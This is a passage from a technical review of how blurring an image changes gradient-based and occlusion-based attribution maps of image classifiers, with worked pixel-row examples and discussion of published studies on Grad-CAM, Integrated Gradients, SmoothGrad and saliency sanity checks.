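| σ = 2.5 | 4 | 0.01 | −1 at pixel 4, +1 at pixel 5 |
| σ = 3 | none | 0 | zero everywhere |

At σ = 1 the differences at the three central positions are 0.24, 0.40 and 0.24, all above 0.15, so three adjacent gates are open. Their contributions cancel at pixels 4 and 5, where one gate adds 1 and the next subtracts it, and only the contributions at the two ends remain. The map now marks the foot and the top of the ramp instead of the place where the edge was. The gradient is identical to the clean one up to a blur width of about 0.57, and then it jumps.

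From σ = 1 to σ = 2, the score drops by three quarters but the map doesn't change. At σ = 3, the largest difference is 0.13, which is too small to open any gate, so the score and gradient are both zero. This is the zeroed layer from the theorem's exception, and any stronger blur gives the same blank map. A more sensitive detector would still find the ramp.

At σ = 2.5, the outer gates have closed and the central one is barely open. The map is again identical to the clean map, although the score has fallen by 99%. Someone who compared only the maps would conclude that the blur had no effect.

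Blurring can also change the map completely while leaving the score the same. Without the 0.15, the detectors respond to any rise, so the score is the total rise along the row, which is 1 with or without blur. But every gate on the ramp is now open, so a blur with σ = 1 moves the gradient out to pixels 1 and 8 if the software cuts off the blur weights at 3σ.

### How close real networks are to a flip

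The worked row has a handful of relevant gates, while the first layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million for a 224 × 224 image. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) derives how far an image can move in any direction before the first gate flips. For a unit with input z, the distance to its threshold is |z| divided by the length of ∇z, the derivative of z with respect to the pixels. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius within which the input gradient is guaranteed to stay constant.

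In the worked row, the closed gates in the flat areas set that radius at 0.11. The blur moves the row by 0.21 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) before any gate flips, because the change isn't directly toward the nearest threshold.

The radius is much smaller in trained networks. Lee and colleagues measured it for a small fully connected network that classified MNIST's handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The median over 10,000 test digits was 0.0006, and the largest value was 0.0091. No two test digits lay in the same linear region. A blur with σ = 1 moves the single row above by 0.43. If MNIST pixels are on the same scale from 0 to 1, a blur of that size would cross the nearest threshold of a typical digit even if only 1% of its movement went in that direction. It seems safe to assume that any visible blur flips gates. How much the map then changes depends on how many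 gates flip and how large each jump is, neither of which the radius measures.

Computing the exact radius was impractical for a ResNet-18 on 299 × 299 pixel photographs, so Lee and colleagues sampled small pixel changes around each photograph and measured how far the gradient moved, as the sum of its absolute changes. The median was 777 for random changes, about 70% of the 1,118 for the worst changes they found. This suggests that a gradient can be unstable in most directions, not only in a few that an attacker has to look for. They did not test blur, which removes detail in a systematic pattern and may affect the gradient differently from both random and worst-case changes.

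### Explaining the blurred pixels or the sharp ones

There are two ways to differentiate the score of a blurred image, and they give different maps. The first treats the blurred pixels as the input and returns g(Bx). This is what someone computes when they run an attribution method on a digitally blurred image or an out-of-focus photograph.

The second treats the blur as part of the model. The function is now h(x) = f(Bx), whose input is the sharp image, and the chain rule gives

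∇h(x) = Bᵀ g(Bx)

For each sharp pixel, the matrix Bᵀ adds up the derivatives with respect to all the blurred pixels that pixel contributed to, weighted by how much it contributed to each. For a Gaussian blur, Bᵀ equals B away from the image borders, so the second map there is a blurred copy of the first. A program returns the second map if the blur is a layer in the code it differentiates.

For the worked row at σ = 1 the two maps are:

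| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(Bx) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bᵀg(Bx) | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.39 | −0.19 | +0.19 | +0.39 | +0.24 | +0.05 |

Both are correct. Raising pixel 6 of the blurred row by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01. Raising pixel 6 of the sharp row by 0.01 before blurring raises the score by only 0.0039, because the blur spreads the change over several pixels, and most of it falls where the gradient is zero.

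The second map, Bᵀg(Bx), is smooth whatever the network does, because Bᵀ reduces fine patterns in the map by the same factor as B reduces them in a photograph. Its smoothness is therefore not evidence that the network has switched to coarse features. For example, a linear classifier can't change its weights w or its strategy, but its first map is w and its second is the blurred weights Bᵀw.

The first map need not be smooth, even though the blurred image is. The last matrix in the chain is W¹, which holds the first-layer filters, so g(Bx) is always a weighted sum of those filters placed at various positions. If the filters contain fine detail, the map usually does too. In the worked row, the map consists of two isolated spikes on a gentle ramp. Much of the fine structure in g(Bx) describes how the score would respond if detail missing from the blurred image were added. That response is real,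 but a viewer could easily mistake the structure for evidence the network used to score the blurred image.

### From the first layer to the last

If the first layer's filters move one pixel at a time, as in VGG-16, filtering a blurred image gives the same result as blurring the filtered image, except at the borders. So before the ReLU, each first-layer feature map for the blurred image is a blurred copy of the corresponding map for the sharp image.

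The ReLU breaks this symmetry. The ReLU of an average is never larger than the average of the ReLUs. For example, −0.5 and +0.5 average to 0, which has a ReLU of 0, but their ReLUs average to 0.25. Blurring therefore cannot increase the first layer's total output over a feature map, although it may open individual gates, as it did at positions 3 and 5 of the worked row. The rule no longer holds in later layers, because they add some feature maps and subtract others.

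Flips accumulate with depth. The derivative for one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score, and a path contributes only if every gate along it is open. VGG-16 has 15 layers with ReLUs. If the blur independently closed a tenth of the open gates in each layer, only 0.9¹⁵, or about a fifth, of the open paths would remain open. Real gates aren't independent, and blurring also opens some gates, so this only illustrates how modest changes in each layer could produce a very different gradient.

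Experiments on trained networks support parts of this account. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) compared the filter outputs of VGG-16 for a photograph of a Persian cat and for a blurred copy with σ = 2, which the network classified as a toy poodle. The outputs changed only slightly in the first convolutional layer but a lot in the last. Dodge and Karam conclude that small early changes grow through the network, though their evidence is a visual comparison for a single image.

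In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) compared the on/off patterns in VGG-16 for a sharp photograph and a copy with a defocus blur of radius 8. At each of the five pooling layers, they recorded which channels were positive and which were zero at every position, then counted how many differed between the two images. They resized the blurred image before passing it to the network, which reduced the effective radius to about 5 pixels, roughly as wide as a Gaussian with σ = 2.7. The patterns differed at all five layers. This result also comes from one example image, but it is the most direct evidence that blur flips gates throughout a trained network.

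The two results seem to disagree about the early layers, where Dodge and Karam saw little change and Vasiljevic and colleagues saw a lot. The second experiment used a wider blur, but the two experiments also used different measures. When a unit's output drops from 0.01 to zero, its value hardly changes, but its gate closes, and the backward pass depends on the gate. Early feature maps that look almost the same can therefore produce different input gradients.

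Vasiljevic and colleagues repeated the comparison on a copy of VGG-16 given extra training on sharp and blurred images. The on/off patterns for the two versions of the photograph now nearly matched at the fifth pooling layer, but they still differed strongly in the early layers. Because the gradient with respect to the pixels passes back through those early layers, it could change under blur even if the network's late features and predictions have become largely insensitive to blur.

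In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) used a larger sample. As a control for a study of generated images, they blurred 793 photographs of scenes and recorded the outputs of 64 units in the last hidden layer of an Inception v3. A very mild blur (nominally σ = 1, but equivalent to about 0.74 in a 3 × 3 window) lowered the average output of 22 units, while the other 42 rose or stayed level. A stronger blur lowered 37. This fits the expectation that outputs in late layers, unlike those in the first, can move in either direction.

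In about three quarters of cases, each blur lowered the value of units that had been close to their maximum on the sharp photograph. Some of this drop is probably a selection effect, because a unit chosen for a high value has more room to fall than to rise. JPEG compression, which leaves most edges in place, lowered the value of such units in 68% of cases.

These three experiments show that blur changes feature maps and gates in trained networks, but none computed an input gradient. The last step, from changed gates to a changed pixel map, is a derivation, though a strong one because the algebra is exact for a ReLU network.

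### Pooling

Average pooling gives each position in its window an equal share of the returning gradient, with or without blur. Under max-pooling, blur can change which position wins and receives the whole gradient. Suppose a filter responds with 0.8 to a thin whisker and with 0.6 to each position along a broad stripe, so that a window of four positions holds

0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.6

with 0 to the left of the window and 0.6 to the right. Blurring with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns this into 0.4, 0.35, 0.45, 0.6. The output of the pooling step falls only from 0.8 to 0.6, but the gradient moves from the first position to the last, from the whisker to the stripe. Because blur weakens thin structures faster than broad ones, switches of this kind should tend to favour broad ones. That is an inference from the filter, and none of the experiments above tested it.

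Lee and colleagues note that max-pooling adds boundaries at which the gradient can jump, while average pooling and convolutions with large strides add none.

### Saturation and softmax

Besides moving or erasing a gradient, blur can create one when the sharp image saturates an edge detector, leaving it with a zero gradient. For example, let d be pixel 5 minus pixel 4 of the row, and let the score be 1 − ReLU(1 − 2d), which rises with d and levels off at 1 when d reaches 0.5.

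For the sharp row, d is 1, the score is 1, and the gradient is zero. After a blur with σ = 1, d falls to 0.40, the score falls to 0.80, and the gradient becomes −2 at pixel 4 and +2 at pixel 5. The clean map is blank and the blurred-input map shows a strong edge, although the evidence for the edge is now weaker. So an input gradient doesn't have to weaken as the blur increases, and a stronger map isn't a sign of stronger evidence.

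Softmax saturates too, and this matters for anyone who differentiates a probability instead of a raw score. With two classes whose raw scores are f₁ and f₂, the probability p of the first class has the gradient

∇p = p(1 − p)(∇f₁ − ∇f₂)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. A blur that lowered p from 0.99 to 0.5 would therefore make the gradient about 25 times larger, even if it flipped no gate. If p fell further, to 0.01, the factor would return to 0.0099.

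With more than two classes the pattern of the map can change as well as its strength. For the logarithm of the probability of class c,

∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c)(∇f_c − Σ qⱼ ∇fⱼ)

where the sum runs over the rival classes and qⱼ is the share of rival j in the probability that class c leaves over. The map is a contrast between class c and a weighted mixture of its rivals. If a blur makes the rivals of "Persian cat" less like other cats and more like small dogs, the mixture changes, and so does the map. This can happen even when f₁, f₂ and the rest are all linear, so the immunity of the linear classifier applies to raw scores and not to probabilities. Mehrpanah and colleagues make use of the same fact, since log-probabilities have second derivatives to study even in a ReLU network.

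Programs usually rescale a map before displaying it, which hides a change in overall strength. A change in the mixture of rivals remains visible.

Trained networks lose confidence under blur. Dodge and Karam found that the probability of the correct class fell with image quality for their example photographs in all four networks they tested. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured the entropy of VGG-16's probabilities, which shows how widely they are spread across classes. Over the ImageNet validation photographs, it rose from 1.18 for sharp images to 2.61 with a defocus radius of 4 and 3.80 with a radius of 8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to an even split among about 3, 14 and 45 classes. A network that moves from three plausible classes to 45 is no longer in the saturated part of the softmax, and many more classes now have substantial probability, so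 the gradients of its probabilities must have changed considerably, regardless of any change in the gates.

Loss of confidence can also change which class ranks first, and many programs differentiate the top-ranked class's score by default. For the blurred Persian cat, that class would be "toy poodle". Even in a linear classifier, g(Bx) for "toy poodle" would differ from g(x) for "Persian cat", because each class has its own weights. Measuring how blur changes a gradient therefore requires keeping the class fixed, as Lee and colleagues did by always differentiating the score of the true label.

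## Why attribution methods differ in their response to blur

Even for a fixed class, attribution methods respond differently to the same blur, because most of them combine the gradient with something else that the blur also alters. A linear classifier is the simplest example. Its input gradient is the weight vector w, which blur leaves unchanged. SmoothGrad averages many copies of w, so it also returns w, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Gradient × input, and IG from a black baseline, both give pixel i the score wᵢxᵢ, which changes with the pixel's value even though the weight stays the same. For a classifier that subtracts pixel 4 from pixel 5, both methods give pixels 4 and 5 scores of 0 and 1 on the sharp row, and −0.30 and 0.70 after a blur with σ = 1.

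### Pixel values in gradient × input

The edge detector from the last section also has gates. At σ = 2, three of them are open and the score drops from 0.85 to 0.10. The table compares three methods on that row, with a black baseline for IG. All other pixels score zero.

| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, sharp | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gradient, σ = 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Gradient × input, sharp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
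| Gradient × input, σ = 2 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| IG, sharp | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| IG, σ = 2 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The plain gradient shifts only because gates flip, and its magnitude stays the same after the blur. Gradient × input multiplies this shifted gradient by the blurred pixel values, which are 0.22 at pixel 3 and 0.78 at pixel 6. In the sharp row, the pixels on the dark side of the edge scored zero because they were black. The blur turns them grey, so pixel 3 gets a negative score.

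Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't make the map track the score. The total of gradient × input falls from 1 to a little over a half, while the score falls by almost nine tenths. They differ because each open gate subtracts a constant 0.15 from the score, and constants don't affect the derivative.

### The whole path in Integrated Gradients

IG attributions do fall with the score. The path from black to the blurred row consists of dimmed copies of that row, so the blur changes every image on the path except the black one at the start. A fraction α of the way along, each difference between neighbours is α times its final value. On the sharp row, the central gate opens at α = 0.15 and stays open to the end of the path. On the blurred row, it opens only at about α = 0.75, and the gates on either side open at about 0.85. Each gate therefore contributes over only a short final stretch,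 so the attributions shrink. They sum to the score, 0.10, as completeness requires when the black baseline scores zero.

Integrated gradients (IG) helps where the plain gradient is misleading. At σ = 2.5, the plain gradient was identical to that of the sharp row, although the score had fallen by 99%. IG gives no pixel in the blurred row more than 0.04, compared with up to 0.85 in the sharp row. Rescaling the map for display hides this difference, so the total attribution should appear next to the map.

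IG also responds to blur more gradually in this example. When a gate has just opened for the full image, the gradient jumps, but IG changes little because the gate is open along only a tiny part of the path. This advantage depends on the network's constant bias terms. In a ReLU network without them, dimming an image scales every unit's input by the same factor and never flips a gate, so IG from black equals gradient × input and jumps whenever the gradient does.

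In real networks, adding up gradients along a path also adds up noise. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found that gradients along the straight path are an order of magnitude larger than the slope in the direction of the path. Much of what IG adds up therefore describes changes that the path never makes. These contributions need not cancel, because gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar, so pixels with no influence on the output can get sizeable scores. Blurring the input changes the whole path, so it presumably changes this noise too. Some of the difference between the IG maps of a clean image and a blurred one may therefore be unrelated to the evidence in either image.

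### Noise and nearly closed gates in SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and the noise can push a closed gate back over its threshold. At σ = 3 the pixel row's gradient is zero everywhere, but its largest difference, 0.13, is just below the threshold of 0.15. If each pixel receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is within the range Smilkov and colleagues favored, the central gate opens in about 45% of the noisy copies. Gates in the flat areas, which are farther from the threshold, open in about 14%.

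Neighbouring gates partly cancel as before, leaving a broad, weak map that peaks at −0.07 at pixel 2 and +0.07 at pixel 7. On the sharp row, the same noise gives −0.86 at pixel 4 and +0.86 at pixel 5. SmoothGrad thus still shows a trace of the edge after the detector has stopped responding to it. This trace comes from noisy copies of the blurred row, not the row itself, so whether it is an advantage depends on what the map is for. As the blur width grows, the map fades without the sudden jumps of the plain gradient.

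### Feature maps in Grad-CAM

On VGG-16 with a 224 × 224 image, each cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid covers 16 pixels in each direction, so a shift like the one in the table, from pixel 4 to pixel 3, usually doesn't change the map. Grad-CAM also averages the derivatives over all positions, which removes any change that only moves gradient from one position to another.

In some networks, blur cannot change the weights Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and passes the averages to a linear layer, so the derivative of a raw class score with respect to each feature map is a fixed number, whatever the image. Blur can change a Grad-CAM map computed from these derivatives only through the feature maps themselves. VGG-16 has further layers with ReLUs after its last convolution, so blur can change the Grad-CAM weights as well.

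Grad-CAM's coarse grid hides shifts of one or two pixels, but it easily shows a change in which features respond most strongly. For example, one feature map might respond to whiskers with a value of 4 in the cell over a cat's face, and another to the outline with a value of 3 in a cell over its back, both with a weight of 1. If blur reduces these values to 1 and 2.5, the brightest cell moves from the face to the back, perhaps a hundred pixels away. Grad-CAM can therefore look very steady under a mild blur and then change abruptly, and in this example the change would faithfully reflect the change in feature responses.

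### Guided Backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Closed ReLU gates block the gradient as usual, and open gates also block it wherever it is negative. The resulting map is much cleaner than an input gradient, but it is no longer the derivative of anything the network computes. Wang and colleagues see a clear drawback in the method, which cannot show evidence against a class.

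Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why Guided Backpropagation produces clean images. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer, using random weights. For any image patch, the ReLU is active only for filters whose dot product with the patch is positive. The average of those filters points in the same direction as the patch, because their random components in other directions cancel. Guided Backpropagation adds these filters with positive weights only, so it approximately reproduces the patch. Together, the patches reproduce the input image, whichever class is being explained. The ordinary gradient adds the same filters with positive and negative weights in equal measure, so the sum is noise.

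Nie and colleagues estimate that this takes only on the order of a thousand filters, each 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, for an error below 0.1. They extend the argument to deeper random networks. It is harder to apply to trained networks, because learned filters no longer point in all directions equally. But on a trained VGG-16 and a picture of a tabby cat, Guided Backpropagation still gave almost the same map whichever class they chose, while the input gradient changed a great deal.

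If an attribution method approximately returns its input, blurring the photograph also blurs the map, and the edges widen in both. For untrained networks, this follows from the theorem for random weights, but for trained networks it is only a plausible guess.

### Maps that resemble edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map after each step with the original. A map that explains what the network has learned should change substantially. They ran the test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on small networks with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). In a companion test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then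 compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

When the network's layers were randomised, the input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, which counted as passing the test. Guided Backpropagation maps, and their product with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Gradient × input and IG fell in between. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph from the absolute values after several blocks of layers were random.

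These surviving maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues explain the likeness with a network simple enough to differentiate by hand: one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where w is the filter, a is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, and the sum runs over the nine positions around the pixel. The pattern of those nine gates determines the value completely. Uniform regions share one pattern and hence one value, while edges have patterns of their own and stand out. Any filter will do this, random or trained.

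Blur changes such a map by spreading each edge over a wider strip of pixels and shifting where the gates change, as it did for the pixel-row detector without its threshold. A map can accurately trace blurred edges without showing anything about what the model uses.

A simple control is to repeat the comparison on a copy of the network with random weights. If blur changes the copy's maps in the same way, the change is weak evidence about what the network learned. None of the studies of randomised weights discussed here compared the two networks on blurred inputs, so how much of the effect depends on learning is unknown.

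### Replies to the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) raised the first objection before *Sanity Checks* appeared. Their paper, *A Note about*, replied to an earlier workshop paper from the same group as *Sanity Checks*, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They examined IG on MNIST and attributed the apparent insensitivity to the way it was measured. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline these score zero in any network. If the comparison also ignores signs, the shared zeros alone push the rank correlation close to 1. Among the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as for two random gradients multiplied by the same digit. With signs kept, it fell to zero. *Sanity Checks* accordingly reports results both with and without signs.

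The shared zeros also matter for blur, because blurring turns the black pixels around a stroke grey. Pixel 4 of the row had to score zero in the sharp version, but it scores −0.04 in the blurred one. Part of the difference between the two IG maps therefore comes from a change in which pixels can have a nonzero score.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the surviving bird-like shapes to the factor (x − x′) in IG. When they used only the average gradient along the path, without this factor, the maps of a randomised Inception network looked random from about the third randomised layer. Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, was about half as high as with the factor. They advise users to compare maps with and without it. On the pixel row at σ = 2, leaving out the factor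 makes the map symmetrical about the edge, with equal and opposite values at pixels 3 and 6 and at pixels 4 and 5. The detector treats the two sides of the ramp alike, and the IG map in the table is lopsided because one side is brighter.

Other critics question what the test shows even when the measurement is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can determine the result. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the maps for a random network and a trained one might both correctly highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which pictures were incomplete. In another, they joined two small photographs and let only one determine the label. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly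 different maps for trained and random networks on these tasks, and in the examples shown for the paired photographs it marked the one that determined the label.

Yona and Greenfeld's results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld varied the network, while Nie and colleagues varied the class within one network. A method can respond to what a network has learned in general and still be nearly useless for distinguishing the evidence for "tabby" from the evidence for "toy poodle". This distinction matters for blur because a blurred photograph often raises the scores of several wrong classes at once.

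Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. The test rewards dissimilarity, and structural similarity depends on how far two maps vary together, so two maps of unrelated noise get a near-perfect result. Some of the input gradient's success may therefore come from its speckle. They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's processing intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer, trained or random, can make the lake relevant. In a ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry signals past each block, class scores remained correlated with the original ones after they randomised a layer, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

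Binder and colleagues replaced patches of the image with patches from a blurred copy and observed the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better in this test than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This is evidence in its favour, but the test has whatever problems blur has as a way of removing information.

Their point about speckle also applies to blur experiments. Two speckled maps will have low structural similarity whether or not the evidence the classifier uses has changed, so a study that ranks methods by the similarity between their maps for clean and blurred inputs will tend to rate smooth methods as more stable. The ranking needs a baseline, such as the similarity after a change to the input that is too small to see.

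Recent results also vary with the network, which supports Yona and Greenfeld's caution. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, randomised only the classifier at the top of its network and found an average rank correlation with the original maps of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad over 40 images. SmoothGrad's correlation dropped to around 0.3 only when earlier blocks were random too, so much of its map came from low-level image structure. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports moderate to strong changes for all the methods it tested, with the largest for Grad-CAM on ResNets. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing it necessary but not sufficient, though it is necessary only if the randomisation changed what the network responds to.

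*Playing the network backward* (2026) compared attribution maps with the routes through the network that connect the output to the pixels. Image by image, the change in the routes under randomisation was almost unrelated to the change in the map, with rank correlations no larger than 0.19 in either direction. A map that stays the same under blur is therefore weak evidence that the network is still doing the same calculation.

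### Methods that use no gradients

Some methods use only the classifier's scores and compute no derivatives. Occlusion covers one part of the picture after another and records how far the score falls. LIME divides the picture into segments, hides various combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. RISE applies many random, smooth-edged masks to the picture, one at a time, and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the score high.

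A gate flip makes the gradient jump but not the score, so the maps from these methods change gradually as blur gradually increases, as long as the masks stay the same. This avoids the jumps, which are the most erratic part of the plain gradient's behaviour.

Occlusion methods still test the same classifier on the same blurred picture. On the pixel row at σ = 3, the score is already zero, and since this detector never gives a negative score, no patch can lower it. A black patch on the bright side would raise it by creating a new edge at the patch's border. If a classifier recognised a cat by whiskers that the blur has erased, covering where they were will have little effect. The occlusion map will correctly show that the area no longer matters, but not what the classifier would have used in the sharp photograph.

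The masks add another difficulty, because a partly covered photograph may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, studied this with a network whose weights they set by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used. The network counts pixels of certain colours and picks the most common colour. They then added channels that react to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the count through random connections, to imitate how unpredictably trained networks respond to unfamiliar input. They conclude that the usual tests, which alter the image, are unreliable under such conditions. Blurring one of their pictures would create unfamiliar colours wherever two patches meet, even before any mask is applied.

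A hard-edged occlusion patch is the sharpest thing in a heavily blurred photograph, so the occlusion score may mostly measure the classifier's response to the patch's outline. This is a reason to prefer masks with edges about as soft as those in the photograph.

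## Measured changes in the explanations of blurred images

In 2022, two groups, one in Singapore and Spain and the other in Bordeaux, reported that blur visibly changes the Grad-CAM maps of trained networks. The apparent size of the change depends on the measure, and the groups disagree about whether the change is a fault in the map.

### Comparing two maps

Let a be the clean map and b the blurred-input map, each written out as a list of scores, one per pixel. A simple comparison is their Pearson correlation,

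r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the average scores. It is 1 when the maps have the same pattern and around 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so a map whose total attribution has collapsed can still correlate perfectly with the clean one.

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) combines three other measures in a benchmark called FASS. Rank correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks of the two maps, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the result. Top-k overlap takes the k highest-scoring entries of each map and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If two lists of 100 share 50 entries, the overlap is 50/150, or a third.

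Structural similarity compares the maps window by window, here in windows of 11 × 11 pixels, and averages the results. For one window it is

(2mₐm_b + c₁)(2vₐ_b + c₂) / ((mₐ² + m_b² + c₁)(vₐ + v_b + c₂))

where mₐ and m_b are the mean scores in the window, vₐ and v_b the variances, and vₐ_b the covariance. The constants c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009 prevent division by zero, but they also have a side effect. FASS first rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and a map with a few extreme pixels is then almost flat everywhere else. In a flat window the constants outweigh the variances. If the two maps are about equally bright there, the result is close to 1 even when their faint patterns don't match.

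The Lipschitz ratio divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

‖A(x) − A(Gx)‖ / ‖x − Gx‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. Stability tests often measure the largest such ratio among images close to x. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports this maximum for six network architectures, along with max sensitivity, the largest change in the map without the division.

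The row of pixels from the earlier sections shows how these measures behave. On the sharp row, the input gradient marked pixels 4 and 5. After a blur with σ = 1 it marked pixels 3 and 6. Without their signs, the two maps over pixels 1 to 8 are:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred-input map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

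The two maps have a correlation of −0.33 and a top-2 overlap of zero, although each mark moved by only one pixel. If we average the scores in pairs (pixels 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), both maps become 0, ½, ½, 0, and their correlation is 1. A coarse map such as Grad-CAM's can therefore get a far higher similarity score than a pixel map after the same small shift.

The Lipschitz ratio can also mislead by falling when the map isn't returning to its clean state. Between σ = 1 and σ = 2, the gradient of this row stays the same, so the change from the clean map does too. But the row's distance from the original grows from 0.43 to 0.67, so the ratio falls from 4.6 to 3.0.

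### Grad-CAM maps of blurred photographs

The more detailed measurements come from Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, a later version of the study of privacy-protecting cameras mentioned in the first section. They retrained the last two blocks of an ImageNet-trained Inception v3 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 13,395 photographs. They scaled the photographs to at most 1000 × 1000 pixels and blurred them at widths up to σ = 32, which would be about σ = 7 in a copy shrunk to 224 pixels. This is a heavy blur, since patterns in the large photograph keep more than half their contrast only if they repeat at intervals longer than about 170 pixels.

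For each photograph, Zhang and colleagues correlated the map for the blurred input with the map that a regular network, never trained on blurred images, produced for the clean input. Both the correlation and classification performance fell as the blur width increased. The researchers call the correlation "CAM Faithfulness", an unfortunate name because the reference map is for a different image.

The main example is a photograph of a man with a fish. The map for the unblurred image highlights the fish, while the maps for the blurred images highlight the man or the background. At σ = 24 and σ = 32, the regular network predicted "dog", so the maps at those blur widths explain a different class as well as a different image.

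The softmax may add to the change, because the paper's formula differentiates a class's probability rather than its raw score. Grad-CAM's weights can then shift as the mix of rival classes changes, and correlation doesn't remove that effect.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trend, but steeper, in 44,902 pictures from wearable cameras, where the network had to recognise the wearer's activity. They repeated this test with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Xception. Blurring lowered the maps' correlation with the clean ones in every network, but less in the more accurate networks. In a third experiment, the maps of a network that captioned photographs correlated poorly with the clean ones even at σ = 1, a blur barely visible in most photographs. Captioning is a harder task, and the network performed poorly at every blur width, so this result may be due more to the network than to blur.

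For comparison, the researchers shifted the colours of the wearable-camera pictures towards orange or blue. The maps changed less than under blur, and performance also fell less. In pilot tests, snow, fog and frost changed the maps moderately, noise and JPEG compression changed them a little, and brightness and contrast hardly changed them at all. The weak effect of brightness agrees with the earlier analysis of edge filters. The full ranking is harder to interpret because the alterations may not have been equally strong. A fairer comparison would first match their strength, for example by how much each one reduces accuracy.

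### Why training on blurred images did little for the maps

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned networks, meaning they trained already trained networks further, on blurred photographs with the correct labels. This improved classification, but on the wearable-camera pictures it raised the correlation with the clean maps by less than 44% over the regular network. They attribute this to the training objective, which contains only the classification error. A network that recognises a blurred fish from the man's posture satisfies that objective just as well as one that uses the fish itself.

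They therefore added the map to the objective. A regular network first produces a clean map for each sharp photograph. A new network then receives the blurred copy and learns by minimising

L = L_label + ω L_map

where L_label is the usual classification error, L_map is the mean squared difference between the new network's map and the clean map, and ω sets the balance between them. This needs no human annotation, but it assumes that the clean maps are right.

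Training on Grad-CAM's output is technically difficult because Grad-CAM already contains a derivative, which must itself be differentiated. Zhang and colleagues solved this by building the Grad-CAM calculation into the network as extra layers, so that the error in the map can pass back to the weights. The benefit was smaller when they added the map error to the objective as a plain number with no derivative. A version also trained to estimate the blur width of its input handled all the widths almost as well as networks trained for a single width.

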